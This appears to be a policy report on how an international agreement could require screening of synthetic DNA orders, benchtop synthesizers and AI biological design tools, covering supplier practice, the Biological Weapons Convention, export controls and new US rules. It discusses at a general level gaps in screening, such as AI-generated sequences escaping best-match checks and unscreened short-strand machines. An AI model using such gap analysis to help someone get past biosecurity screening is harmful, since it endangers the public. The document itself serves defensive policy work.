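# An international agreement on AI biology tools and synthetic DNA: what it would need to cover and how it could be enforced

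## How synthetic DNA is made, ordered and designed with AI

Synthetic nucleic acids are strands of DNA or RNA manufactured from a written sequence rather than extracted from an organism. Laboratories buy them from commercial suppliers, usually online, or make them on their own machines, and researchers increasingly use artificial intelligence to design the sequences. The same materials could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin, so many suppliers check what they are selling and to whom. Most of these checks are voluntary, and they vary widely between countries. No treaty deals specifically with synthetic DNA or the AI tools that help design it.

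### From a text file to a tube of DNA

DNA carries genetic information in a chain of four chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. RNA is a close chemical relative that cells use, among other things, to carry a gene's instructions to the machinery that builds proteins. Because the information lies in the order of the bases, a scientist can store a gene as a text file, edit it on a laptop and then order DNA with the edited sequence. Nucleic acid synthesis means building a DNA or RNA strand to match such a file, using chemistry or enzymes. Short strands, called oligonucleotides or "oligos", are everyday laboratory supplies. Making gene-length strands is called gene synthesis.

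Synthetic DNA has legitimate uses across most of modern biology. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (Carter, Yassif and Isaac, 2023), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, lists crops, medicines and advanced fuels among the products that depend on it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, synthetic DNA helped laboratories study the new virus quickly and develop tests and vaccines. It has also become cheap, with the cost of gene synthesis falling more than tenfold in a little under twenty years, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024).

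To order synthetic DNA, a customer opens an account with a supplier, enters the sequence in a web portal and pays. The supplier then makes the DNA and posts it. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and firms that do research or manufacturing under contract, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Some buy through a reseller, in which case the company that makes the DNA may not know who will use it.

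### What a screening supplier does

A supplier that screens orders adds several checks to this routine. In sequence screening, software compares each incoming order with databases of known sequences. This screening is meant to detect sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that a rule singles out because they contribute to the harm a pathogen or toxin causes. The usual method is "best match", which *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (Williams and Kane, 2023) describes. The program finds the known sequence that most resembles the order and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a harmful pathogen.

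Suppliers also screen customers, and in practice this starts before an order arrives. Rose and colleagues place the identity check, along with a basic check that the customer is a plausible buyer, at account opening. When the order arrives, the supplier checks the delivery address and payment method. Many suppliers will not ship to a home or a post-office box.

Most orders pass at this point. A person, typically a specialist on the supplier's staff, reviews each flagged order and decides whether the match is a real concern and whether the buyer has a good reason to want the material. A flag doesn't prove bad intent, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests also need pathogen sequences. The reviewer may ask what the DNA is for, look up the customer's publications, or contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The supplier then ships the order, holds it pending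 better answers, or refuses it, and may report a serious case to the authorities.

The weakest part of this procedure is judging customers. Rose and colleagues found no settled view of what makes a customer legitimate, so suppliers decide case by case whether, for example, a scientist needs earlier publications on the subject or a new diagnostics firm needs more than a company registration. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that software for comparing sequences is available free, and one of the free tools comes from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit. Checking a customer, however, takes labor that suppliers must pay for. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted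 check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. If that result holds up in daily business, it would greatly weaken the most common complaint about screening, which is its cost.

### Benchtop synthesizers

A laboratory can buy a benchtop synthesizer, often along with the manufacturer's own chemical supplies, and make DNA on site instead of ordering it from a supplier. Because there is no order, nobody outside the laboratory sees the sequence unless the manufacturer has arranged for that.

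Carter and colleagues, who drew on more than 30 expert interviews, expected buyers to like the speed of these machines and the chance to keep sequences confidential. In 2023 the machines could reliably print strands of up to about 200 bases. The interviews suggested they would print much longer strands within two to five years, so that figure is already becoming outdated.

To keep both checks, Carter and colleagues propose that the manufacturer vet the buyer before the sale and go on verifying who uses the machine afterwards, and that the machine send each sequence out for screening before printing it. They acknowledge that this takes away some of the privacy that attracts customers to these machines. The United States has nonetheless adopted a version of the proposal for machines that federally funded laboratories buy (NTI staff, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What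 about everyone else?*, 2026). The security of benchtop machines still gets little attention. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in November that, as far as they could tell, nobody works on it full-time (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

### Design tools and language models

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, that helps to design proteins, genes or organisms. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. RFdiffusion generates designs for new proteins. The Evo models work at the scale of whole genomes and can generate systems of many genes. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) argues that these differences matter for policy because a structure predictor mainly helps people understand existing biology,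 while a tool that generates new sequences can produce designs that resemble nothing in a screening database and so are harder for best-match software to judge.

Unlike design tools, general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained mostly on text. Training them is so expensive that only a few companies can compete at the top, whereas design tools often come from university laboratories or start-ups. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) compared RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, with GPT-4, then the leading language model. RoseTTAFold had 130 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and would have cost about $10,000 to train. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion and cost $63 million. Both models are now old, but the comparison still explains why rules that single out AI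 models by the computing power used to train them would miss many design tools.

Academic developers also tend to release their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer control access to it or keep its safety features in place. The alternative is managed access, in which the developer or a host offers the tool only to vetted users. This hinders science, because other researchers rely on open models to reproduce and extend published work.

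At the design stage, a design tool produces technical output such as a predicted structure or a candidate sequence. A language model can explain the literature, suggest which tool to use, interpret the output and help when an experiment fails, so it may matter more for people with little training. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of June 2026 published by GEN, states that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties. It also calls the evidence on what this means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed", which is fair, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Mehta and Hopkins add that AI agents, which carry out chains of tasks without step-by-step instruction, and automated laboratories compound the advances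 in design.

### Why so many proposals concentrate on synthesis

However much AI contributes at this stage, the result is still a computer file. Moulange and colleagues call the point where a design becomes material the "digital-to-physical frontier", and policymakers noticed it long before current AI models existed. In 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended focusing on the step where someone orders synthetic DNA and a company fills the order. Files can be stored anywhere and a model with open weights can't be recalled, but an order needs a company to make the product and comes with a name, an address and a payment.

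IFP makes the most detailed case for this choice. Its contributors spent several months assessing more than 200 other possible intervention points, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. They argue that nearly every route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA at some stage. Unlike an order for pipettes, a DNA order also shows what the buyer wants to make. Fairly few companies make good-quality gene-length DNA because it is hard to produce.

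The ranking calls for some caution because the guide sets out the strategy of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes synthesis screening. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 50 people in the world working on the problem full-time by IFP's own count. But five months later Monrad and colleagues, writing for Sentinel, warned that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and said that they would give it lower priority if that happened. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), writing from Kampala, argue in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that checks on sequences and customers remain essential but are no longer enough on their own.

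The size of the danger is also uncertain. IFP knows of no one who has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and Carter and colleagues stress that a person who has the DNA still faces serious technical hurdles. The case for acting at this step depends on a judgment that those hurdles are becoming easier to overcome, and on the relatively low cost of checking an order.

### The market, and where the 80% figure comes from

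How much an agreement could achieve at this step depends on how many companies it would have to reach. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, about a quarter of them in the United States, a third in China and 11% in the European Union. IBBIS counts more than 700 companies in its Global DNA Synthesis Map. The larger number includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines, according to a description of the map that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Demand is also concentrated. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases.

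Companies with about 80% of the world's capacity in this market are often said to screen voluntarily already. The figure goes back to the founding of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's screening group. In 2006, *Guardian* journalists ordered a piece of a dangerous virus's DNA to a residential address, and Williams and Kane think the embarrassment may have helped push companies and governments to act. In 2009, five firms (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) agreed on a common protocol to screen every gene order and customer, keep records for at least eight years, comply with applicable laws, and reserve the right to refuse orders and alert authorities.

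The five firms' announcement, IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put their combined share of global gene synthesis capacity at "approximately 80 percent" but did not explain how the figure was calculated. Bionity's copy of the release, dated 24 November 2009, attributes the figure to the companies themselves. The trade magazine GEN, reporting the launch, described the 80% as a share of all synthesized genes produced, rather than of capacity, and counted 40 to 50 gene-synthesis companies worldwide.

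The 80% figure then stayed the same while the industry changed. A later IGSC statement on the website SynBioBeta says that since 2009 the consortium has "grown to represent approximately 80%" of capacity, the share it said it had started with. Williams and Kane wrote in 2023 that the group had come to include roughly 80% "of the industry". Neither source gave a new measurement. Rose and colleagues in 2024 and AEI in 2026 are more careful and less specific, crediting the IGSC only with a majority.

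The 80% figure is a self-reported estimate from seventeen years ago, when the industry had perhaps a quarter as many gene-synthesis companies as it does now. It covers gene synthesis but not oligos or benchtop machines. The consortium has since grown and now includes large Chinese firms such as BGI. But membership is weak evidence that a company screens well today, because Rose and colleagues report that the IGSC audits a company's screening only when it joins.

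In the IBBIS map, Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. This is compatible with the older 80% estimate, which weighs companies by capacity, because the map counts each company once and misses firms that screen without advertising it. Probably the big producers screen most of the world's gene-length DNA, while practice among the many small sellers is largely unknown. IFP also uses an 80% figure, but as a target: it wants 80% of companies, including makers of benchtop machines, to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

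Voluntary screening also puts companies that screen at a commercial disadvantage. They have to pay for skilled staff, so competitors that do not screen can charge less, and the price difference matters more as DNA gets cheaper. One country can remove this disadvantage among its own suppliers, but they would still compete with foreign firms that do not screen.

Proposals for international coordination differ mainly in how tightly they would bind governments. The most demanding is a treaty, free-standing or attached to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the ban on biological weapons in force since 1975. It would require countries to pass screening laws and perhaps to control certain design tools. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) takes a looser approach, a shared minimum that each country would put into its own rules. A technical standard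 for screening, ISO 20688-2, was published in 2024, but no country has to adopt it. The least binding option is for countries simply to pass similar laws. Mehta and Hopkins expect this option to rely heavily on American buying power, because foreign suppliers would have to meet American rules to sell to American customers, whether or not their own governments had signed an agreement.

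## What international law already requires

Any of these forms of agreement would add to duties governments already have. The BWC binds the countries that have joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, covers toxins as well as industrial poisons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 with terrorists in mind, binds every member of the United Nations. None of the three mentions DNA synthesis, so what they require of a government whose companies sell synthetic DNA is a matter of interpretation.

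### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I, a country promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It also gives up weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous virus to test a vaccine, but a government that grows the same virus with no peaceful reason breaks the treaty. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) calls this definition "future-proof" because it can adapt to new technology.

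Article III forbids a country to transfer such things to anyone, directly or indirectly, or to help another country make or acquire them. Article IV requires each country to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent people and companies, as well as governments, from developing, producing or acquiring biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. Article IV matters most to DNA suppliers because they are mostly private companies, but it does not specify what the measures should be.

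Article X requires countries to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic and technological development or the exchange of biological agents for peaceful use. This article is likely to be a bargaining point in any new negotiation. Article XII provides for conferences to review how the treaty is working in light of new science.

Those conferences have added some detail. In the declaration of the 2011 BWC Review Conference, the parties agreed that Article I covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", along with their components, and that it applies to all relevant scientific developments. They called for effective export controls under Article III, and for criminal laws and security in laboratories and during transport under Article IV. They did not mention screening DNA orders. The 2006 conference had gone slightly further under Article III, asking for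 controls on access to dangerous agents in a passage reprinted in the BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011). The 2011 declaration omitted that passage but kept a similar point about laboratories under Article IV.

### Toxins and Resolution 1540

A toxin is a poison, such as ricin, that a living thing produces. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the BWC covers toxins whether people make them biologically or by chemical synthesis. Because toxins are also chemicals, the CWC covers them too. Its members may not make, keep or transfer toxic chemicals as weapons, and Article VI requires them to take the "necessary measures" to limit toxic chemicals and their precursors to permitted uses.

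Between 2011 and 2013, a working group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the CWC, considered what "production by synthesis" means in that treaty and concluded that it should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. On that view, the CWC applies to a toxin made with the help of a synthetic gene. It is less clear whether the treaty applies to the gene itself, because DNA that encodes a toxin is not toxic, and it is unclear whether it would count as a precursor. The CWC therefore adds little to the BWC on gene orders, and it does not cover viruses or bacteria.

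The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004) under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) describes it as legally binding on all UN members, so it applies even to those that never joined the BWC. The resolution obliges every country to pass and enforce laws that stop "non-State actors", meaning people or groups without a government's lawful authority, from making or acquiring biological weapons or attempting to. Every country must also set up domestic controls, including "appropriate controls over related materials". Countries must secure these materials in production, use, storage and transport, police their borders, and control exports and their end users.

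Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design or produce a weapon and that are covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list. Export-control lists include synthetic genes, so there is a fair argument that the resolution already requires governments to control those genes at home as well as at the border.

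The resolution leaves many decisions to national governments, however. The World Trade Organization (WTO) points out that neither the resolution nor the committee overseeing it requires any particular control list. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032, with a full review due before December 2027, according to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast*. But a United Nations meeting summary records delegates calling for an end to a political deadlock that had held up the committee's work program and left expert posts vacant. The committee is therefore unlikely to put much pressure on a government that interprets its duties narrowly.

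### The legal case for screening

*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument that these duties lead to screening. Two of its four authors work at IBBIS, which develops screening standards and software, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

They begin with the standard rule for interpreting treaties, set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus built from synthetic DNA is as much a biological agent as one isolated from a patient. Exempting it would also defeat the treaty's stated aim of completely excluding the use of biological weapons.

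Two general principles support this. Under "evolutionary interpretation", a treaty term broad enough to allow for changing circumstances should also cover later technology. Article XII shows that the drafters expected biology to advance. Under "technological neutrality", international law covers new technology unless the text excludes it. The International Court of Justice took this approach in 1996, when it advised that the laws on the use of force and the conduct of war apply to all weapons, including nuclear ones.

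Alexanian and colleagues argue that if the treaty covers synthetic agents, then Articles III and IV and Resolution 1540 oblige governments to take effective measures against them, and those measures must also cover the DNA from which people could make them. Under Article X, the measures must not interfere with peaceful work. Buyers are unlikely to admit to planning an attack, so the practical way to judge intent is by what the customer is ordering and who the customer is, and screening checks both. Without screening, a government has to either let every order through, which neglects its duty to prevent weapons, or treat every order as suspect, which hampers science. They conclude that countries should require screening for both domestic and foreign orders.

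### Does a duty to prevent imply a duty to screen?

The early steps of this argument are hard to dispute. The 2011 declaration supports them almost word for word, and a 2016 review on the Royal Society's website found no concrete example of a development that the BWC did not cover. But the review's contributors worried about future weapons that are neither clearly chemical nor clearly biological.

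The last step is weaker. A general duty to prevent something normally lets a country choose its methods, provided they work. A government could license the laboratories allowed to receive certain genes, or rely on criminal penalties and existing biosafety law. Germany took roughly this position in 2011, when it described the industry's screening practices to the other BWC members and concluded that its existing genetic engineering laws were enough to deter anyone seeking to develop biological weapons. Alexanian and colleagues also acknowledge that no agreement among the parties specifically addresses screening, and they want the next review conference to adopt one.

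Alexanian and colleagues also consider a "minimalist" interpretation of Article I, under which material with any peaceful use, however minor, is not a weapon, so Article IV does not apply and Article X favors giving people access. Nearly every pathogen gene has some peaceful use, so this view would leave hardly any legal basis for screening. They answer that governments do not act on this view, citing research by Raxter, who found that countries weigh the benefits of risky research against the possible harm from accident or misuse and add rules accordingly. This is good evidence that the BWC allows countries to restrict risky material, but much weaker evidence that it requires them to, because under the Vienna Convention later practice settles a treaty's meaning only when it shows that the parties agree on that meaning.

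The parties have agreed on screening only in general terms. In 2012 they all accepted that countries should support the benefits of gene synthesis while keeping its use consistent with the treaty, but this does not require any particular screening method. Britain had called screening relevant to Article IV in 2011, and in 2018 Australia suggested "careful regulation" of the distribution of synthetic DNA. In a working paper, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, saw a need to regulate synthetic biology without holding back development. Iran insisted in 2015 that new science must never become a pretext for trade limits.

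*Necessary Measures*, a law article on Stanford's website, goes much further than Alexanian and colleagues. It argues that the United States guards access to synthetic DNA so poorly that it is already violating Article IV, and therefore federal law, which includes the treaty. If that is right, many other countries with DNA suppliers are probably in breach too, though few governments would accept that conclusion.

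A more defensible reading is that Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires a government to take some effective measure against the misuse of synthetic DNA, and that screening is the best-known candidate. As screening becomes cheaper and more common, a government with neither screening rules nor a good substitute will find it harder to claim that it has taken the necessary measures. But nobody could work out from Article IV which sequences a supplier must check or which customers it must refuse.

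### Export controls and the Australia Group

The most detailed international rules on synthetic DNA come from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985 with fifteen members and now includes 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2025). China is not a member. Participation is voluntary, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Members keep common lists of sensitive goods, but each member decides whether to license an export.

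For genetic material, the current list is the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026). It covers genetic elements, including those "chemically synthesized in whole or in part", that code for any gene specific to a listed virus or for all or part of a listed toxin. It covers genes from listed bacteria and fungi only if they are a significant hazard or could make another organism more harmful. Viral genes don't have to meet this test, so the list includes even those that are harmless by themselves.

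The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers automated synthesizers designed to make continuous strands longer than 500 bases. Members have tightened the rule since an older version, which set the threshold at 1,500 bases and applied only to machines with error rates below 5%. The current list would still not cover a benchtop machine limited to about 200 bases.

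The same list covers software for these synthesizers if it is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The United States added this control to its regulations in October 2021 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* rule. The group also controls "technology", which it defines as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item.

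National laws follow these lists closely at the border but much less closely within the country. Alexanian and colleagues reviewed the export rules of countries known to have synthesis companies, including China, India, Japan, the United States and the members of the EU, and found nucleic acids on every export list. A 2022 UN review found that 40% of member countries had export lists for biological materials, so at most about that share control exports of synthetic DNA.

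The domestic lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea, by contrast, name whole pathogens and leave out synthetic nucleic acids. The legal definitions in Canada, Germany, Singapore and Switzerland look broad enough to include synthetic DNA, but those countries' lists do not include it. A Japanese supplier may therefore need a license to send a viral gene to a laboratory in Singapore, yet Japan's domestic pathogen controls would not apply if it sold the same gene to a customer in Japan. One reason is that some countries wrote their domestic lists to protect laboratory workers rather than to stop weapons. The gap is still odd, since Article IV and Resolution 1540 both require domestic controls, and an attacker may well prefer a local supplier.

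A few countries do control synthetic DNA domestically:

- The United States regulates nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of certain viruses or that encode the toxic forms of certain toxins.
- France requires permission to produce or transport listed material, including some viral and bacterial sequences.
- Britain requires notice to the government before anyone keeps or uses listed material, and Hungary also has a notification rule.
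- Denmark requires a permit to make, hold or sell it, while South Africa requires a declaration before transport.

Most of these rules regulate people who hold or move particular material, and do not require suppliers to screen every order. But Alexanian and colleagues point out that a supplier cannot comply with a list of controlled material, or an export list, without checking what it has been asked to make. Sequence screening is therefore already an indirect legal duty in many countries, at least for listed genes, though few governments have explained how to do it. Customer screening has less legal support, because a supplier may need to know little more than the buyer's location to apply an export rule.

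Some governments are moving toward explicit rules. By January 2026, New Zealand had a bill that would make screening compulsory, the European Commission had proposed legislation that refers to screening, and South Korea had passed a law on synthetic biology.

### AI models and digital designs

A government that used an AI tool to design a biological weapon would plainly violate Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing one by any means. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires governments to make it a crime for a private person to do the same or attempt it. It is much less clear whether governments must control a design tool, or a file containing a dangerous sequence, when the person holding it has no hostile purpose.

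The broad reading starts with Article IV, which obliges countries to prevent the "development" of weapons, and development includes design. The 2011 declaration applies Article I to all relevant science, and Resolution 1540 covers technology that someone could use for "design". The Australia Group's definition of technical data includes plans, formulae, models and engineering designs, and its controls apply to electronic transfers. On this reading, emailing an unpublished design for a listed toxin to someone abroad could already require a license. A private AI model built specifically to design such toxins might also be covered.

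The narrow reading relies on the objects the texts name. Article I covers agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and a computer file is none of these. Resolution 1540 covers technology only if it is already on a list or within a relevant arrangement, and no Australia Group entry names biological design tools. The group's software control applies to programs designed for the listed synthesizers, and a general protein-design model is not designed for them. The group's definition of technical data includes "models", but it lists them with blueprints and diagrams, and there is little reason to think the drafters meant neural networks.

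American rules extend the export controls to technology for developing the synthesizer software, which could include proprietary algorithms, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software*. The rules are still far from covering AI design tools in general.

The narrow reading is more convincing for most of today's design tools, largely because the Australia Group does not control software or technology "in the public domain", meaning anything available without restrictions on sharing it further. Many academic models with open weights would qualify for this exemption, as would the pathogen sequences that scientists have published. Basic scientific research is also exempt from the technology controls. At their June 2026 plenary, members discussed AI and noted its benefits and risks, but the Australia Group (2026) statement announced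 no control on AI models.

Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue in *Redefining Biological Weapons* that AI and other new technologies are outpacing the BWC's definition of a weapon. Bijl and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. The definition may not be the main problem for design tools, because it can cover any weapon made with AI and still give governments no guidance about the software on a researcher's computer.

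### The gaps a new agreement would have to fill

An agreement that only repeated Article IV for synthetic DNA would change very little. To add to existing law, it would have to deal with at least the following:

- No treaty or Security Council resolution expressly requires suppliers to screen orders or customers.
- Many countries control exports of synthetic genes but not domestic sales.
- There is no binding common list of sequences of concern. The Australia Group's lists are voluntary and organized mainly by organism, so they may miss a new design that does the same harm as a listed gene.
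- Export rules give suppliers little help in deciding whether a customer is legitimate.
- Synthesizers that make strands of 500 bases or fewer fall outside the Australia Group's equipment control, and an export license does not by itself provide for screening what a buyer prints later.
- The status of AI design tools and unpublished digital designs is uncertain, and the public-domain exemption takes in many models with open weights.
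- Neither the BWC nor Resolution 1540 specifically requires suppliers to keep records of their orders, or governments to warn one another about a suspicious buyer.
- The BWC has no body to check compliance, since talks on creating one failed, and the Resolution 1540 committee is a poor substitute.
- Article X protects peaceful trade only in general terms, so a new agreement would need to state how quickly a legitimate order should go through and what a wrongly refused customer can do about it.

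## Writing the duty to screen orders and machines

A treaty on synthetic DNA would bind governments, which would then have to bind companies through their own laws. Its central clause would commit each country to requiring screening, and the wording would decide whether suppliers in different countries make the same checks. Drafters can borrow plenty of text from the screening rules that companies, standards bodies and several governments have written since 2009. The newest American rules are in the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026.

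### The new American policy

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as a series of reactions to events. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could do harm. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a fuller version, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. It set baseline standards for the industry and recommended good practice for everyone else involved, but it was still voluntary.

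In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. It was to start in April 2025 and become stricter in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump gave the office 90 days to revise or replace it. The replacement, NSTM-6, came out 15 months after that deadline.

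NSTM-6 will require laboratories that receive federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved companies, which the policy calls Adherent Suppliers. HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep a public list of these companies, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. The requirements take effect in phases and apply in full from October 2027.

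To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up a DNA or RNA strand) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep its screening records, including its exchanges with customers, for at least eight years.

NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency, has the largest job. It will write the standards for screeners, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for recognizing them, and test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. Until now, suppliers have mostly vouched for their own screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report for China Science Daily, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

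Endy also doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding", as NTI points out, and a later administration can rewrite it all because it is executive policy, not law. Every other part of the system depends on NIST. If the agency verifies no screeners by October 2027, no supplier can qualify and funded laboratories will have no one to buy from. A treaty that copies this design should include a simpler duty that applies until the testing body is ready, such as screening against an existing export-control list.

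### Bills in Congress and the June 2026 letter

Only Congress can extend screening to everyone who sells or buys synthetic DNA in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have proposed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The bill would also order a review of the government's biosecurity powers. The article describes several narrower bills, including one that would have NIST develop technical standards and another that would limit federal agencies to verified suppliers.

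The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. The merged bill would require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. It would also have NIST test screeners, including with AI-designed sequences. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

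Support for a law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose scholars helped organize the letter, the signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, national-security specialists and leaders of American synthetic DNA companies. Former White House officials also signed. The signatories asked Congress to act in the current session and to set one national standard instead of leaving the states to pass conflicting laws.

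Some of the signatories would benefit from the law they want. Suppliers that already screen would no longer lose business to cheaper rivals that don't, and the legal duty would fall on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies. The signatories may still be right, and support from the companies it would regulate helps a treaty. But Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the main policy risks, and large suppliers could well prefer requirements that small competitors cannot afford.

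### The texts side by side

Other governments have chosen different legal instruments. Britain issued voluntary guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025 as a regulation, which would apply to companies directly, without national legislation. The technical standard ISO 20688-2 deals mainly with the production and quality of synthetic genes, but also covers biosecurity. The IGSC's screening protocol is the oldest of these texts and has been in daily use the longest.

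| Text | Legal force and stage | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Voluntary; in use among member companies since 2009 | Screening of every gene order and customer; records for at least eight years; a right to refuse orders |
| HHS guidance | Voluntary; issued in 2023; NSTM-6 will supersede the relevant parts | Checks by suppliers, resellers and machine makers; records of transfers of sequences of concern |
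| ISO 20688-2 | Voluntary standard; published in 2024 | Biosecurity screening as part of good production practice for gene fragments, genes and genomes |
| UK guidance | Voluntary; issued in October 2024 | Sequence and customer screening by suppliers; responsible buying by users |
| EU Biotech Act | Commission proposal of December 2025; Parliament and the member governments must agree before it becomes law | Would bring screening into EU law for sensitive biotechnology products |
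| New Zealand bill | Awaiting passage in January 2026 | Would make screening compulsory |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills; they lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them | S. 3741 would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and tests |
| NSTM-6 | Condition of federal funding; issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Approved suppliers, verified screeners, a 50-nucleotide threshold, eight-year records and locked machines |

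The voluntary texts reach the companies that were already willing to screen. Of the binding texts, only NSTM-6 has a fixed date for taking full effect, and it covers only part of one country's market. Negotiators working on an agreement now could therefore draw on several good models for its technical content, but on very little experience of enforcing a general legal duty to screen.

### Who has to screen

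The United States placed the duty on buyers who receive federal funding. This didn't require a new law, because a government can attach conditions to its own grants. The method also works on foreign companies, which must qualify to keep their American university customers.

Its drawback is that it leaves many people out. According to *A risk-based framework*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A person planning an attack is also unlikely to pay for the order with a federal grant. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told *Science* he hopes suppliers will extend the new checks to all their customers. Some probably will, because running two systems in one company is awkward. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

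A rule based on research funding would work even less well in a treaty, because some governments fund little research and so have little to withhold. The agreement should instead require each country to place the duty on suppliers by law, and it must specify which sales the duty covers. S. 3741 covers sales to American customers. NTI wants a merged bill to cover sales to foreign customers too, which is essential for an international agreement. If each country required screening only for its own buyers, a supplier in a member country could send unscreened DNA to a buyer in a country that hasn't joined. A rule that applied only to companies on a country's own soil would still let unscreened DNA arrive from abroad. The duty should therefore cover every order filled from a member country's territory and every order delivered into it.

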